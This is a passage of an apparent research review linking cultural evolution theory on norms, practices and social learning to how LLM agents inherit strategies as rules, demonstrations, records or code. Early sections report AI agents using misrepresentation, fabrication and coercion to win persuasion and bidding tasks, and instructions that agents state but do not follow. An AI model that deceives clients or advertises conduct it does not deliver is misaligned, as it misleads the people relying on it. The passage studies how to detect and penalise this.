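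The comparison fits agents best when outsiders can read their inherited texts. If customers choose agents by reading their published instructions, payoffs favor instructions that read well. A clause such as "always verify your sources" can then spread even if no agent acts on it. Like the unused rules in the donor game strategies, it could start to affect behavior later, for instance under a new base model.

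### Measuring what the payoffs reward

An operator can check for this problem by separating what agents claim from what they deliver. Let *s* be the quality an agent claims, *y* the quality it delivers and *w* its payoff. The regression that Lande and Arnold used for traits that change together then becomes:

*w* = *a* + *b*ₛ·*s* + *b*ᵧ·*y* + error

If *b*ₛ is positive, an agent that delivers a given quality earns more by claiming more. If *b*ᵧ is close to zero, better work has little effect on payoff when claims are equal. In the market for promises without checks, payoffs depend only on the claims.

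As with overstated self-ratings, exaggeration matters mainly when some agents exaggerate more than others and earn more as a result.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 8,800 simulated trials, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with persuading the juror. Several honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with success, so the reward did not require deception, though it did nothing to discourage it.

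An association between false claims and winning can mislead, because an agent may lie more when its case is weak or when the client seems receptive. When the client is a language model, the operator can test the effect of false claims directly. Someone who has the private profiles corrects the false claims in a finished pitch, and the client then chooses again. If a different bidder wins, the false claims probably secured the contract. The operator should also show the client a version that is reworded just as much but keeps the false claims, in case the change in style affected the choice. For Ying and colleagues' 50 scenarios, the two tests would take about 100 extra decisions per model.

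The result also helps set a penalty. Suppose false claims raise an agent's chance of winning a $1,000 contract by 30 percentage points, a gain of $300 on average. If audits catch one false claim in five and the agent keeps the contract either way, the fine must exceed $1,500 to make lying unprofitable. A client could instead ask for something hard to fake, such as a finished sample of the work.

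## What cultural evolution theory says about passing on norms and passing on practices

People also learn rules in words but succeed or fail by what they do. A norm is a shared standard for what one ought to do, and people can state it without following it. They can also keep up a practice, a regular way of acting, without being able to state it. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and habits change as people learn them from one another, disagree about how norms and practices pass between people and what would survive if learners received only statements.

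### Copying instructions and copying products

In 1976, the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for anything people pass on by imitation, such as a tune or a way of making pots. Critics objected that imitation is too inaccurate for selection to work. Dawkins replied with two thought experiments in his foreword to *La máquina de los memes* (Blackmore, 2000), the Spanish edition of *The Meme Machine* by the psychologist Susan Blackmore.

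Dawkins compares two chains of twenty children. In the first, a child copies a picture of a Chinese junk, the next child copies that drawing, and so on. Dawkins expects the last drawing to look nothing like the original. In the second, a child learns to fold a paper junk and teaches the next child. Sometimes a child will forget a step, and everyone further down the line will make the wrong thing. Otherwise, he expects the twentieth junk to be about as good as the first. If the fifth child folds clumsily, the sixth will still see that the corners should meet in the center, and will fold them properly.

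Blackmore calls the first process copying the product and the second copying the instructions. In *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2018), she argues that copying instructions is more accurate because successors don't inherit accidents that happen to a product while someone is making or using it. Genes work this way too, since a child doesn't inherit a parent's scars. But useful accidents are also lost. If the fifth child's crooked fold made the boat float better, the sixth child would still straighten it.

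The instructions can be passed on without words. Dawkins points out that a Japanese child could teach an English child to fold the junk without a common language. An apprentice who sees a carpenter hit his thumb with a hammer knows not to copy the mistake. In both cases, the learner works out a rule by watching someone carry it out. A learner who receives only a written rule has no performance to check it against.

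Exact wording can also be hard to preserve without understanding. The Marginalian (2013) quotes Dawkins on a school prayer that he and other boys learned from each other by ear. They didn't know what it meant, and over time the words turned into nonsense. Dawkins compares understanding to DNA proofreading, because people who understand a sentence can repair a garbled word.

On this account, a statement is a good thing to pass on if it names the steps and learners understand it, and what is mainly lost is any skill it leaves out. But many human traditions don't separate instructions from products neatly. Blackmore's own example is music, which people can learn by ear from a performance or buy as one of many identical copies of a recording.

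### Learning from what successful people do

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built many of the mathematical models in this field. In their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, learners watch what other people do and estimate the belief or rule behind it. The estimate may be wrong, and two people can act alike for different reasons. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) quotes Richerson and Boyd's example of the bowline knot, which people may tie in exactly the same way while picturing it differently.

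Richerson and Boyd also describe several biases in what learners adopt. Learners may favor whatever is most common, or copy successful people. Content also matters. Sperber and Claidière imagine two jokes that the same number of television viewers decide to retell. If 80% of them forget one joke within a month and only 20% forget the other, the second is much more likely to become a standard joke.

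The preference for successful people works like selection by payoff, and Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use the Price equation to calculate how far it reaches. Take hunters who hold different beliefs about how long an arrow should be. Younger hunters see how much game each hunter brings home and learn from the best. The part of the change in the average belief that comes from selection is:

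*λ* · *ρ* · Var(*y*)

Here *y* is the arrow length a hunter believes in, *λ* is the effect of that belief on the hunter's success, and *ρ* is the effect of success on the chance of being a role model. Suppose the variance in beliefs is 4 square centimeters, each extra centimeter adds half an animal to a hunter's catch, and each extra animal raises the chance of being a role model by 10% of the average. Selection then adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 centimeters to the average belief in each round of learning.

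If hunters state firm opinions about arrows but use whatever arrows are at hand, *λ* is zero and success has no direct effect on which opinions spread, as in the shuffled population of donors. A good hunter's success may come from walking quietly. A learner who follows that hunter through the forest may pick up the habit, but one who only hears the hunter's views on arrows will not.

### Adaptation without exact copies

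The anthropologists Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer objected that learners don't copy ideas accurately enough for selection to produce lasting improvements. Henrich and Boyd grant that copying is inaccurate but argue that this doesn't rule out such improvements.

Suppose there are two beliefs, A and B. Everyone in a population starts with A, and each learner watches one person and infers the wrong belief 20% of the time. The share holding A falls to 80%, then 68%, then 61%, and soon approaches 50%. Now suppose each learner watches ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them. Learners misread any one person as often as before, but when everyone holds A, only about 2% of learners end up with B, so the population as a whole copies accurately despite frequent individual errors.

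The correction depends on learners making independent mistakes. If a rule is worded so that everyone misreads it in the same way, hearing it from ten people instead of one doesn't help.

Henrich and Boyd's model of skills doesn't require any accurate copies. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount *α*, but their results vary, and a few do better by luck. With *β* as the measure of that variation, the average skill changes in each round by:

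−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves if the group is large enough. When the typical loss is four times *β*, the group needs at least 31 learners, and when it is six times *β*, it needs at least 227. Henrich used this model to explain why people in Tasmania lost complex technologies over the last 8,000 years, after the number of learners suddenly fell.

Improvement in this model comes from lucky mistakes that later learners can copy. An apprentice can notice that a canoe maker has begun to cut the hull at a better angle, even if the canoe maker hasn't noticed. If apprentices received only the canoe maker's old rule in words, they would lose the better angle, and each generation would have to discover it again.

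In a third model, Henrich and Boyd consider learners who distort ideas in a consistent direction. Their example is farming in Illinois, where most landowners and tenants divide the crop either equally or two to one. Perhaps simple ratios are easier to remember, so people who see some other division tend to recall it as the nearer of these two. A ratio that people's memories converge on in this way is an attractor, like those in the chains of rewritten texts.

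Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose ideas of a fair division began evenly spread between two simple ratios, which acted as attractors. In each round, learners moved halfway from what they had observed toward one of these ratios. People who favored the two-to-one division were up to 5% more likely to be role models. Almost everyone soon held one of the two ratios, and the two-to-one division then gradually spread because its holders were copied slightly more often. If 40% of people start near that ratio, it would take about 53 rounds to reach 90%, ignoring chance. Henrich and Boyd conclude that strong attractors determine which options exist, and selection then determines which of them becomes common.

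### Rebuilding ideas toward what comes naturally

Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that this conclusion depends on treating attraction as certain. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a learner who observes a two-to-one contract never mistakes it for an equal one. When Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic, they find that both attraction and selection affect the final outcome.

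The outcome of the farming example changes if learners who see a two-to-one contract remember an equal division 10% of the time and make the opposite mistake 2% of the time. Two-to-one contracts still have their 5% advantage, but they now settle at about 23% of the population instead of taking over. Without the advantage they would settle at 17%, so selection still has an effect, but a smaller one than the learners' bias.

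In Sperber's view, learners usually rebuild an idea from incomplete evidence, using what they already know, rather than copying it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student who takes notes from the board and corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake, because the student already knows the word.

Claidière and colleagues also show how a variant can win without being better at reproducing itself. In a hypothetical example, each use of the pronunciation "dah-ta" for "data" leads to five more uses of "dah-ta" and four of "day-ta". Each use of "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" but only 0.1 of "dah-ta", because "day-ta" fits English better. Both pronunciations produce copies of themselves equally well, but "day-ta" grows from 0.1% of uses to 86% in 40 steps because learners change "dah-ta" to "day-ta" much more often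 than the reverse. They treat selection as a special case of attraction in which nearly all of a variant's success comes from producing more of its own kind.

Sperber and the supporters of memes disagree about what counts as copying. *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (Sperber, 2000) argues that one item can help cause another very similar item without the second being a copy. Blackmore describes Sperber's example of people copying drawings in a chain. A scribble gets worse with each copy, but a wobbly five-pointed star soon becomes a regular one. Dawkins thinks people are accurately copying an instruction to draw a star, while Sperber thinks they are producing a shape they already know. These explanations could be tested by giving the wobbly star to people who have never seen a regular one. If their copies stay wobbly or get worse, the neat stars in the original chain came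 from what the people drawing them already knew.

This difference matters for norms expressed in words. Claidière and colleagues note that a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to work out its meaning, including whether it covers all dogs or only terriers. Similarly, learners can repeat "treat your neighbors fairly" exactly while disagreeing about what fairness requires. If only the sentence is passed on, each generation will rebuild the practice from its own habits and expectations. The practice can be very stable if those habits are stable, but the sentence only partly explains that stability. If the habits change, the practice can change even though the wording stays the same.

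Sperber and Claidière describe something similar in cooking. When a foreign stew becomes popular, cooks adjust the proportions without thinking much about it, and their versions drift toward the local style. Eventually the local version becomes the one people have in mind. Local ingredients can push the stew in the same direction, so the bias need not be entirely in the cooks' minds.

None of these researchers claims that one process explains all of culture. Richerson and Boyd say that learners' own modifications are one cause of change, and Claidière and colleagues say that the balance between copying and rebuilding has to be measured in each case. For instance, children learning to tie their shoes have good reason to copy every step, but an experienced cook with a new recipe doesn't.

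### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists use the word "norm" for two things. In 1990, Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren distinguished descriptive norms, or what most people do, from injunctive norms, or what most people approve or disapprove of. People can keep passing on an injunctive norm in words even if most of them don't follow it, in which case it isn't a descriptive norm.

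Messages about norms and messages about practices can have opposite effects on behavior. Cialdini and colleagues tested signs against the theft of petrified wood at a national park in Arizona. Visitors stole nearly 8% of the marked pieces where a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% where a sign asked them not to take any. The first sign was meant to discourage theft, but visitors also learned from it that theft was common.

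The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). People prefer to follow such a norm provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should. A norm can therefore exist while almost nobody obeys it. Everyone at a crowded counter may be willing to queue if the others do, but push forward only because the others are pushing.

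In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested which expectation matters more by having people decide how to divide money with a stranger. Some learned what earlier participants had done, and others learned what earlier participants thought one ought to do. When the two kinds of information conflicted, people's choices followed what others had done. A written rule usually gives information only about what people think one ought to do, so someone who receives it without seeing anyone apply it has no evidence that the first of Bicchieri's conditions holds.

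### Norms without compliance and practices without understanding

People can go on teaching a norm long after they stop following it, because repeating a rule is easier than obeying it. Suppose everyone in a village starts out teaching and following a rule against taking too much firewood. In each generation, 98% of those who learned the rule teach it to their children, but the share of villagers who follow it falls by a fifth. After ten generations, 82% of villagers still teach the rule and only 11% follow it, so asking them about their customs would give a misleading picture of what they do.

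Sanctions can have the same effect, since people often gain by enforcing a rule they break themselves. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn called this "hypocritical cooperation" in 1989. Suppose a villager gains 10 by taking extra wood, loses 3 when a neighbor does so, and loses 1 by scolding the neighbor. The villager does best by taking the wood and scolding the neighbor, if scolding stops the neighbor more than a third of the time. Everyone then hears the rule often and has a reason to hide breaking it. Bicchieri and Xiao's result suggests that compliance would fall further if people could see how often others broke the rule.

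A practice can survive even when nobody understands why it works. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, and let some of the material stand for days before cooking it. Boiling alone would remove most of the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but would leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness after years of eating the roots. Someone who skipped the tedious steps would probably see no harm and conclude they were unnecessary. The steps survive because people learn the whole routine from others and keep to it.

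If the Tukanoans passed on only their own explanation, such as "prepare the root until it no longer tastes bitter", a sensible learner might just boil it. The explanation would fit everything the learner could easily observe, but following it would be dangerous. A full list of the steps would be much safer, even without an explanation. Whether words can replace a practice therefore depends on whether they describe the steps or only what people think the steps are for.

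### Beliefs that people act on

Learners also have to decide whom to believe. In a 2009 article on costly displays and religion, Henrich argues that language made it easier to deceive others, so learners evolved to look for actions that back up what people say. He calls these actions credibility-enhancing displays, and they would seem like a sacrifice to a person who didn't hold the stated belief.

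Eating a mushroom is such a display for the belief that it is safe. Suppose half the people who praise a mushroom believe it is safe. When offered the mushroom, believers eat it 90% of the time and the others eat it 10% of the time. A learner who hears only the praise should give the speaker a 50% chance of being sincere. The learner should raise that to 90% after seeing the speaker eat the mushroom, or lower it to 10% after seeing the speaker refuse.

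A believer gives up almost nothing by making the display, since they expect a pleasant meal. The display also shows only that the speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong about mushrooms. Henrich's mathematical model shows that a learning bias of this kind can keep both a belief and a costly practice common, because people perform the practice when they hold the belief, and others acquire the belief when they see the practice. He uses this result to explain fasting, animal sacrifice and martyrdom.

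Surveys on religion are generally consistent with the theory. In 2017, Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester reported that Americans who had seen more religious displays while growing up were more likely to believe in God, even after allowing for how much religious teaching they had received. Will Gervais, Maxine Najle and Nava Caluori surveyed 1,417 Americans for a 2021 article and found that, of the predictors they compared, having seen few such displays predicted disbelief most strongly.

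These surveys rely on adults' memories of childhood, which their present beliefs may distort. Parents who attend services every week differ from other parents in many ways besides their displays. A 2003 study of 83 American communes by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler gives more mixed support. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices of their members, but secular communes did not. If costly displays make any belief more convincing, they should have helped the secular communes too.

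Henrich's theory also implies that learners can't tell a sincere rule from an insincere one if they only have statements and never see anyone act. A written story about a martyr doesn't completely solve this, since someone can invent the story as easily as the belief.

### Preaching and practicing in front of children

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tested what children learn from adults whose words and actions conflict. In *Preaching and Practicing* (1967), published as a journal article in 1968, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes studied how well children thought they had to perform before rewarding themselves. An adult taught each child a strict or lenient standard and visibly used a strict or lenient one, which gave four combinations.

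Children kept to the strict standard most closely when the adult both taught and followed it. They tended to break standards most often, including lenient ones, when adults were strict with them but lenient with themselves. They broke the lenient standard least when adults were lenient with them but strict with themselves. Rosenhan and colleagues concluded that words and example both strongly affected whether children adopted the standard, and that words had the stronger effect.

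Children who had to earn each reward while a self-indulgent adult took rewards freely saw hypocrisy, but they also ended up with less than the adult. Rosenhan and colleagues suggest that this difference, and the total amount a child received, may have contributed to the rule-breaking.

Experiments on generosity gave a different result. They often used a miniature bowling game like the one in *Elicitation of Charitable Behavior in Children* (1966), in which 120 children won gift certificates that they could keep or give to charity. James Bryan and Nancy Walbek (1970) added preaching to this kind of game. Children watched an adult give away or keep winnings while recommending generosity, greed or neither. The children's donations depended on what the adult had done, and the preaching made little difference.

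J. Philippe Rushton (1975) ran a similar experiment with 140 children aged 7 to 11 and tested them again after eight weeks. An adult played either generously or selfishly and then preached generosity, selfishness or neither. The psychologist Adam Grant summarized the results in the *New York Times* in 2014. Children who had watched a selfish adult gave little, whatever the adult had preached. Those who had watched a generous adult donated as follows.

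| What the generous adult preached | Children's donations compared with the norm |
|---|---|
| Generosity | 85% higher |
| Neither | 85% higher |
| Selfishness | 49% higher |

Preaching selfishness did reduce the effect of a generous example, and children in that group gave about a fifth fewer tokens than those in the other two. But preaching generosity added nothing to a generous example. After eight weeks, children who had seen a generous adult say nothing gave 31% more than those who had also heard the adult preach generosity.

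This last result is weak evidence against the theory of credibility-enhancing displays, which suggests that a sermon backed by action should be especially convincing. The children were divided among six combinations of words and actions, with at most about 23 in each group, so a few unusually generous children could have produced the difference. The result of Rosenhan and colleagues fits the theory better, because children adopted the strict standard most when the adult both taught and followed it.

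The two kinds of experiment may have found different effects of words because the words had different purposes. In Rosenhan and colleagues' work, adults taught the child a definite standard for the game. In the generosity experiments, adults praised or criticized giving in general and left the decision to the child. A precise instruction may guide behavior where a general recommendation does not, although the experiments also differed in what the child would give up by following the adult.

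Children can also learn an adult's words and actions separately. David Myers draws this conclusion in his textbook *Psychology* from Rushton's experiment and a 1975 experiment by Marnie Rice and Joan Grusec. Children who had watched a hypocrite tended to do what the adult did and say what the adult said. If they later teach other children in the same way, the norm of generosity and the practice of selfishness can both continue without weakening each other.

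Some preaching does change what children do. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, Eisenberg and Geisheker had adults talk to 278 third and fourth graders about sharing. Each adult gave an empathic, normative or neutral message, and either had or lacked power over the children. For example, some children heard their own principal, while others heard a principal from another school without knowing the speaker was a principal. The empathic message increased giving regardless of who delivered it. A statement can thus affect behavior even when the speaker lacks power over the listener, but its content matters. A rule reduced to "you should share" may have lost the content that changed behavior.

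## Choosing whether to hand down rules, examples, records or code

A successor could inherit a written rule, a demonstration of its predecessor at work, a record of past moves and what they earned, or a program that makes the moves. Cultural evolution theorists disagree about how much of a practice survives when learners get only words. Some experiments have tested this by varying what people receive from one another. A few populations of agents already use strategies written as code.

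### Written advice and demonstrations

For *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues recruited 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order in an online puzzle. Participants chose two images at a time to compare, and the images swapped places if they were out of order. People earned more for using fewer comparisons.

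The experiment had 20 populations of 12 generations each. From the second generation on, people learned from both a written description and a demonstration of a predecessor's strategy. In ten populations, learners could see the scores of a sample of eight predecessors and choose up to three of them to learn from. In the other ten, the scores were hidden.

Most people who used a recognizable algorithm used selection sort or gnome sort. Selection sort always makes the same 15 comparisons. It compares the first position with each of the other five, then the second with the remaining four, and so on. Gnome sort compares neighbors, and its next step depends on the result. If the images start in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, it checks 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 3, which it swaps. It steps back to check 2 and 3, returns to where it left off, and checks 4 and 5, then 5 and 6. That takes six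 comparisons, while a random starting order takes about 11 on average.

Selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations with hidden scores, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten where learners could see the scores. Gnome sort was hard to pass on even when scores were visible, since only about 35% of people who learned from a high scorer became high scorers.

Choosing a teacher can make up for such losses. Suppose 35% of learners pick up an algorithm from a teacher who uses it, and nobody rediscovers it. If learners choose one teacher at random, a 20% share of users falls to 7% in the next generation and about 2.5% in the one after. If each learner can pick the best of eight teachers, the chance that at least one of them uses the algorithm is 83%. The share then rises to 29% and settles at about a third. The observed share was higher. More than half of the participants who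 could see scores used gnome sort in the last two generations, probably because some watched several teachers or discovered it themselves.

Thompson and colleagues identified the algorithms from the comparisons people made, not from what they wrote. In a follow-up study, they found that people learned complex algorithms mainly from demonstrations, although descriptions also helped. Selection sort is easier to describe than gnome sort because it is a fixed list of steps, while describing gnome sort requires explaining what to do after each possible result. The follow-up tested whether people could learn from the descriptions, not whether the descriptions were accurate.

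The newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game saw the survivors' scores and written strategies but no demonstrations. If agents learn as people do, complex strategies would have been hard to pass on without demonstrations. But a language model can reread a long set of conditions before every move, so written descriptions may work better for agents than they did for people.

### Making stone tools with and without words

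In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) had 184 adults pass on the skill of making simple stone tools. They compared five ways of passing it on, using six measures of the results. Teaching improved transmission, especially when it included language, but letting learners imitate a toolmaker or work from the finished tools did not.

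Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, point out that in an earlier experiment, teaching with speech and gestures was not significantly better than teaching with gestures alone on any of the six measures. That experiment had only six to eight tutor-learner pairs per method, and no tutors used speech alone. Cataldo and colleagues therefore taught 71 people to strike flakes from a stone and added a group that received only spoken instruction.

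| Instruction | People | Usable flakes | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15% | 1.7 |
| Speech only | 23 | 19% | 2.1 |
| Gestures only | 27 | 27% | 3.0 |
| Speech and gestures | 11 | 30% | 3.8 |

Speech alone was not significantly better than no instruction, and adding speech to gestures made no significant difference. The teaching lasted only five minutes, and one tutor taught everyone, so the weak results for speech may partly reflect that tutor's skill at explaining.

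Striking a stone depends on angles and force that are hard to put into words, whereas an agent's moves in a donor game are numbers that can be written down completely. Even so, the stone-striking experiment is a reason not to assume that words can replace a demonstration just because they help alongside one.

### Records without explanations

People can also improve something they don't understand. In a 2019 experiment, French students tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student made five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student. Over chains of five students, average speed rose from 124 to 146 meters per hour, close to the maximum of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve, as their scores on ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster stayed at about 4.5.

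In 14 other chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, and speeds rose at about the same rate. Two physical principles determine the wheel's speed. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, only 6 covered both, 32 covered one and 18 covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one principle mostly built wheels that fit it. They understood that principle better than students without a theory did, but the other one less well.

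These theories did not make the wheels noticeably slower, though 14 chains are too few to rule out a modest effect. But the theories narrowed what students tried, which could do more harm in a task with many important variables. If an agent passes on an explanation, its successors might similarly stop testing behavior that the explanation leaves out.

The finding is disputed. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the students already knew some basic physics from school. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another study with the same setup in which understanding helped people improve the wheel. A review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, concludes that improvements are more likely to accumulate with teaching or language, but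 can accumulate through selective copying of successful solutions alone.

Explanations may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works to adapt it to new materials or tasks. The wheel experiment could not test this because the track and the goal stayed the same.

A record also has to include enough of the process that led to a result. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which reports an experiment on basket making, notes that people can sometimes work out how to make a simple object by examining it. This is less plausible when the object doesn't reveal how it was made. An agent that inherits only a final balance has the same problem, because many different sequences of moves could have produced it.

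### Strategies first found by machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could keep a strategy they rarely discover themselves. In their task, 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network in which each move won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses at the start to reach moves worth 400 points. In one example, it earned 2,650 points, compared with 1,600 for always taking the largest immediate reward.

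The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the best strategy by practicing on 1,000 networks. Later players saw the previous generation's average scores and chose whose recorded moves to learn from. They reproduced those moves, then tried the same network themselves and received feedback. Every network was new, so copying an old sequence of moves would not have worked on later networks.

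In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, at least some people used the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, people learned it but later lost it. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

Players also wrote down their strategies, but they knew that Brinkmann and colleagues would not pass these descriptions on. In each generation of the populations that had started with machines, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned deliberately accepting losses. So recorded moves can pass on a strategy that many learners can describe. These percentages are shares of all players, including those who never learned the strategy, so they don't show how many people used it without being able to describe it.

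Being able to choose a successful teacher seems to have mattered here too. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners picked teachers at random. In pilot experiments with people, strategies that required long, precise sequences were too hard to pass on. The participants also practiced with feedback, so an agent that only reads a record of moves may learn less from it than they did.

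### Strategies as code

If a strategy is passed on as code, the base model no longer has to interpret it at every move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a Python function that reads the history of the game and returns a move. The function follows the same instructions every time, although these can include random choices. The translation from prose to code can go wrong, but an operator can inspect and test the function before using it.

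The prompts asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, with 25 of each for every model and style of prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o's strategies cooperated when the prompt described the game directly.

| Strategy's attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

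The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved in almost the same way. Most began by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's last move. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either did not reliably distinguish the two attitudes in this game or tended to cooperate even when asked to be neutral.

They then ran populations of 12 agents. All the agents played one another for 1,000 rounds, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to be cloned. Each clone replaced a random agent, and this continued until every agent had the same attitude.

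The clone inherited only the attitude label. For each match, an agent drew at random one of the 25 programs with its label. If an agent did well because it drew an unusually good program, its clone was no more likely to use that program than any other agent with the same label. The code fixed behavior within a match, but selection could only act on the average performance of the 25 programs. Willis and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to study the typical behavior each attitude produced.

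Cooperative and neutral strategies earned nearly the same payoffs, so the label that won is weak evidence about the behavior that survived. With the direct prompt and equal starting numbers, GPT-4o's populations became entirely cooperative in 53% of runs and entirely neutral in 33%. When the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, neutral won in 49% of runs and cooperative in 38%. But pairs of agents with either label earned between 2.8 and 3 points a round under both prompts.

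### Two extensions

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. With the direct prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with one another in at least 99% of moves. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies differed slightly more by attitude, and its neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 88% of moves.

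When the labels started with equal numbers of agents, the cooperative label won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In four of those ten, it beat the neutral label by two percentage points or less, which could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that aggression was at a disadvantage, since the aggressive label started with a third of the agents but won between 2% and 27% of runs, depending on the combination.

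The other extension, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, uses games for groups of 4 or 64 players and labels its strategies Collective or Selfish. When its simulated users imitate one another, they copy only the model and attitude, since users often can't see the strategy their assistant is running. A user who switches draws a new program and keeps it until their model or attitude changes again. A good program can therefore make its user less likely to switch, but other users don't inherit it.

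In groups of 64, the Collective share fell to between 9% and 19% across the three games. Total earnings were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four. These results are compatible with Zúñiga Bolívar's, because the games and labels differ. An agent in a two-player game can respond directly to a partner that defects, whereas agents in these groups saw only how many players had cooperated.

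The studies also treated faulty code differently. In the original experiment, the researchers repaired bugs by hand if it was clear what the code was meant to do. In the group games, programs only had to run without errors, so faulty logic could remain. Zúñiga Bolívar had each model convert its own strategies into code, and acknowledges that differences between models may partly reflect their coding ability.

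### Measuring what a label passes on

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* also describes a test of whether a label corresponds to distinct behavior. The researchers ran each program through all 5,461 possible histories of its opponents' moves in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. They then calculated *d*, the distance between the average Collective program and the average Selfish one, divided by the typical spread of programs within each set.

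If half the agents have each label, each group's average lies *d*/2 from the overall average, measured in units of that spread. The label therefore accounts for this share of the variation in behavior:

(*d*²/4) / (*d*²/4 + 1) = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

The label accounts for half of the variation for Claude Haiku 4.5 in a public-goods game (*d* = 2.0), but only 8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in a shared-resource game (*d* = 0.6). Like *r*² earlier, this share roughly indicates how much of the effect of selection on behavior could reach successors that inherit only the label.

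It is rough partly because three-quarters of the histories lead up to the seventh round, so programs that differ only in early rounds can look similar. An operator could instead weight each history by how often it occurs in real games.

Checking a program on every short history also doesn't guarantee that it will cope with new conditions. When Willis and colleagues gave each move a 10% chance of being reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned about 2.1 points a round against one another, compared with nearly 3 without such errors.

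### A written norm alongside observed payoffs

Agents can also use a written rule together with information about payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents fish from one lake and vote on a shared rule. They aren't told how their actions determine their long-term earnings, but they see what a few other agents recently did and how it turned out.

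The researchers removed each source of information in turn and measured how many rounds passed before the fish ran out or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50.

| Information available | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Other agents' outcomes only | 17.6 |
| Voted rule only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure comes from the overall average of 20.98 and assumes equal numbers of runs in each condition. On these figures, the voted rule helped, but adding information about other agents' outcomes made it less effective. The researchers suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners. An agent that overfishes can look successful until the stock collapses.

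The benefit of the rule depended on the model. With only a voted rule, GPT-4o's populations lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models tested. The reported significance tests appear to compare some conditions with totals that include them, so their *p*-values are unreliable. The table measures survival, so it doesn't show how closely individual agents followed the rule.

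### Choosing what successors receive

The donor-game agent in the earlier example gives back two-thirds of what it receives. A rule can state this exactly, but only if someone has noticed it. A demonstration of one exchange doesn't show whether the agent returns a fraction or a fixed amount. A record of exchanges with several partners can show this, but it may also include lucky gains unrelated to the strategy. Code can calculate two-thirds every time, but it needs another instruction for the first round.

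| Form | What is inherited | Typical failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Stated conditions and actions | It omits what worked, or the model misreads it | Change the rule and see whether moves change as expected |
| Demonstration | A worked example, including unstated steps | The successor copies the moves but misses the rule behind them | Try situations unlike the example |
| Record of play with payoffs | Many moves and their results | The successor copies luck or short-term gains | Test the behavior over full games with new partners |
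| Code | Exact instructions for choosing moves | The translation is wrong, or a situation isn't covered | Run every short history, then longer games and games with errors |

None of these experiments compares all four forms in the same population, so the order of the steps below is inferred. Each step ends with the evidence for it.

1. Keep every agent's moves and payoffs, whatever its successors receive. An operator can write a rule from a record later but can't recover the moves from a rule. (Inferred, partly from Liu's chains of notes, where access to earlier records reduced the largest losses.)
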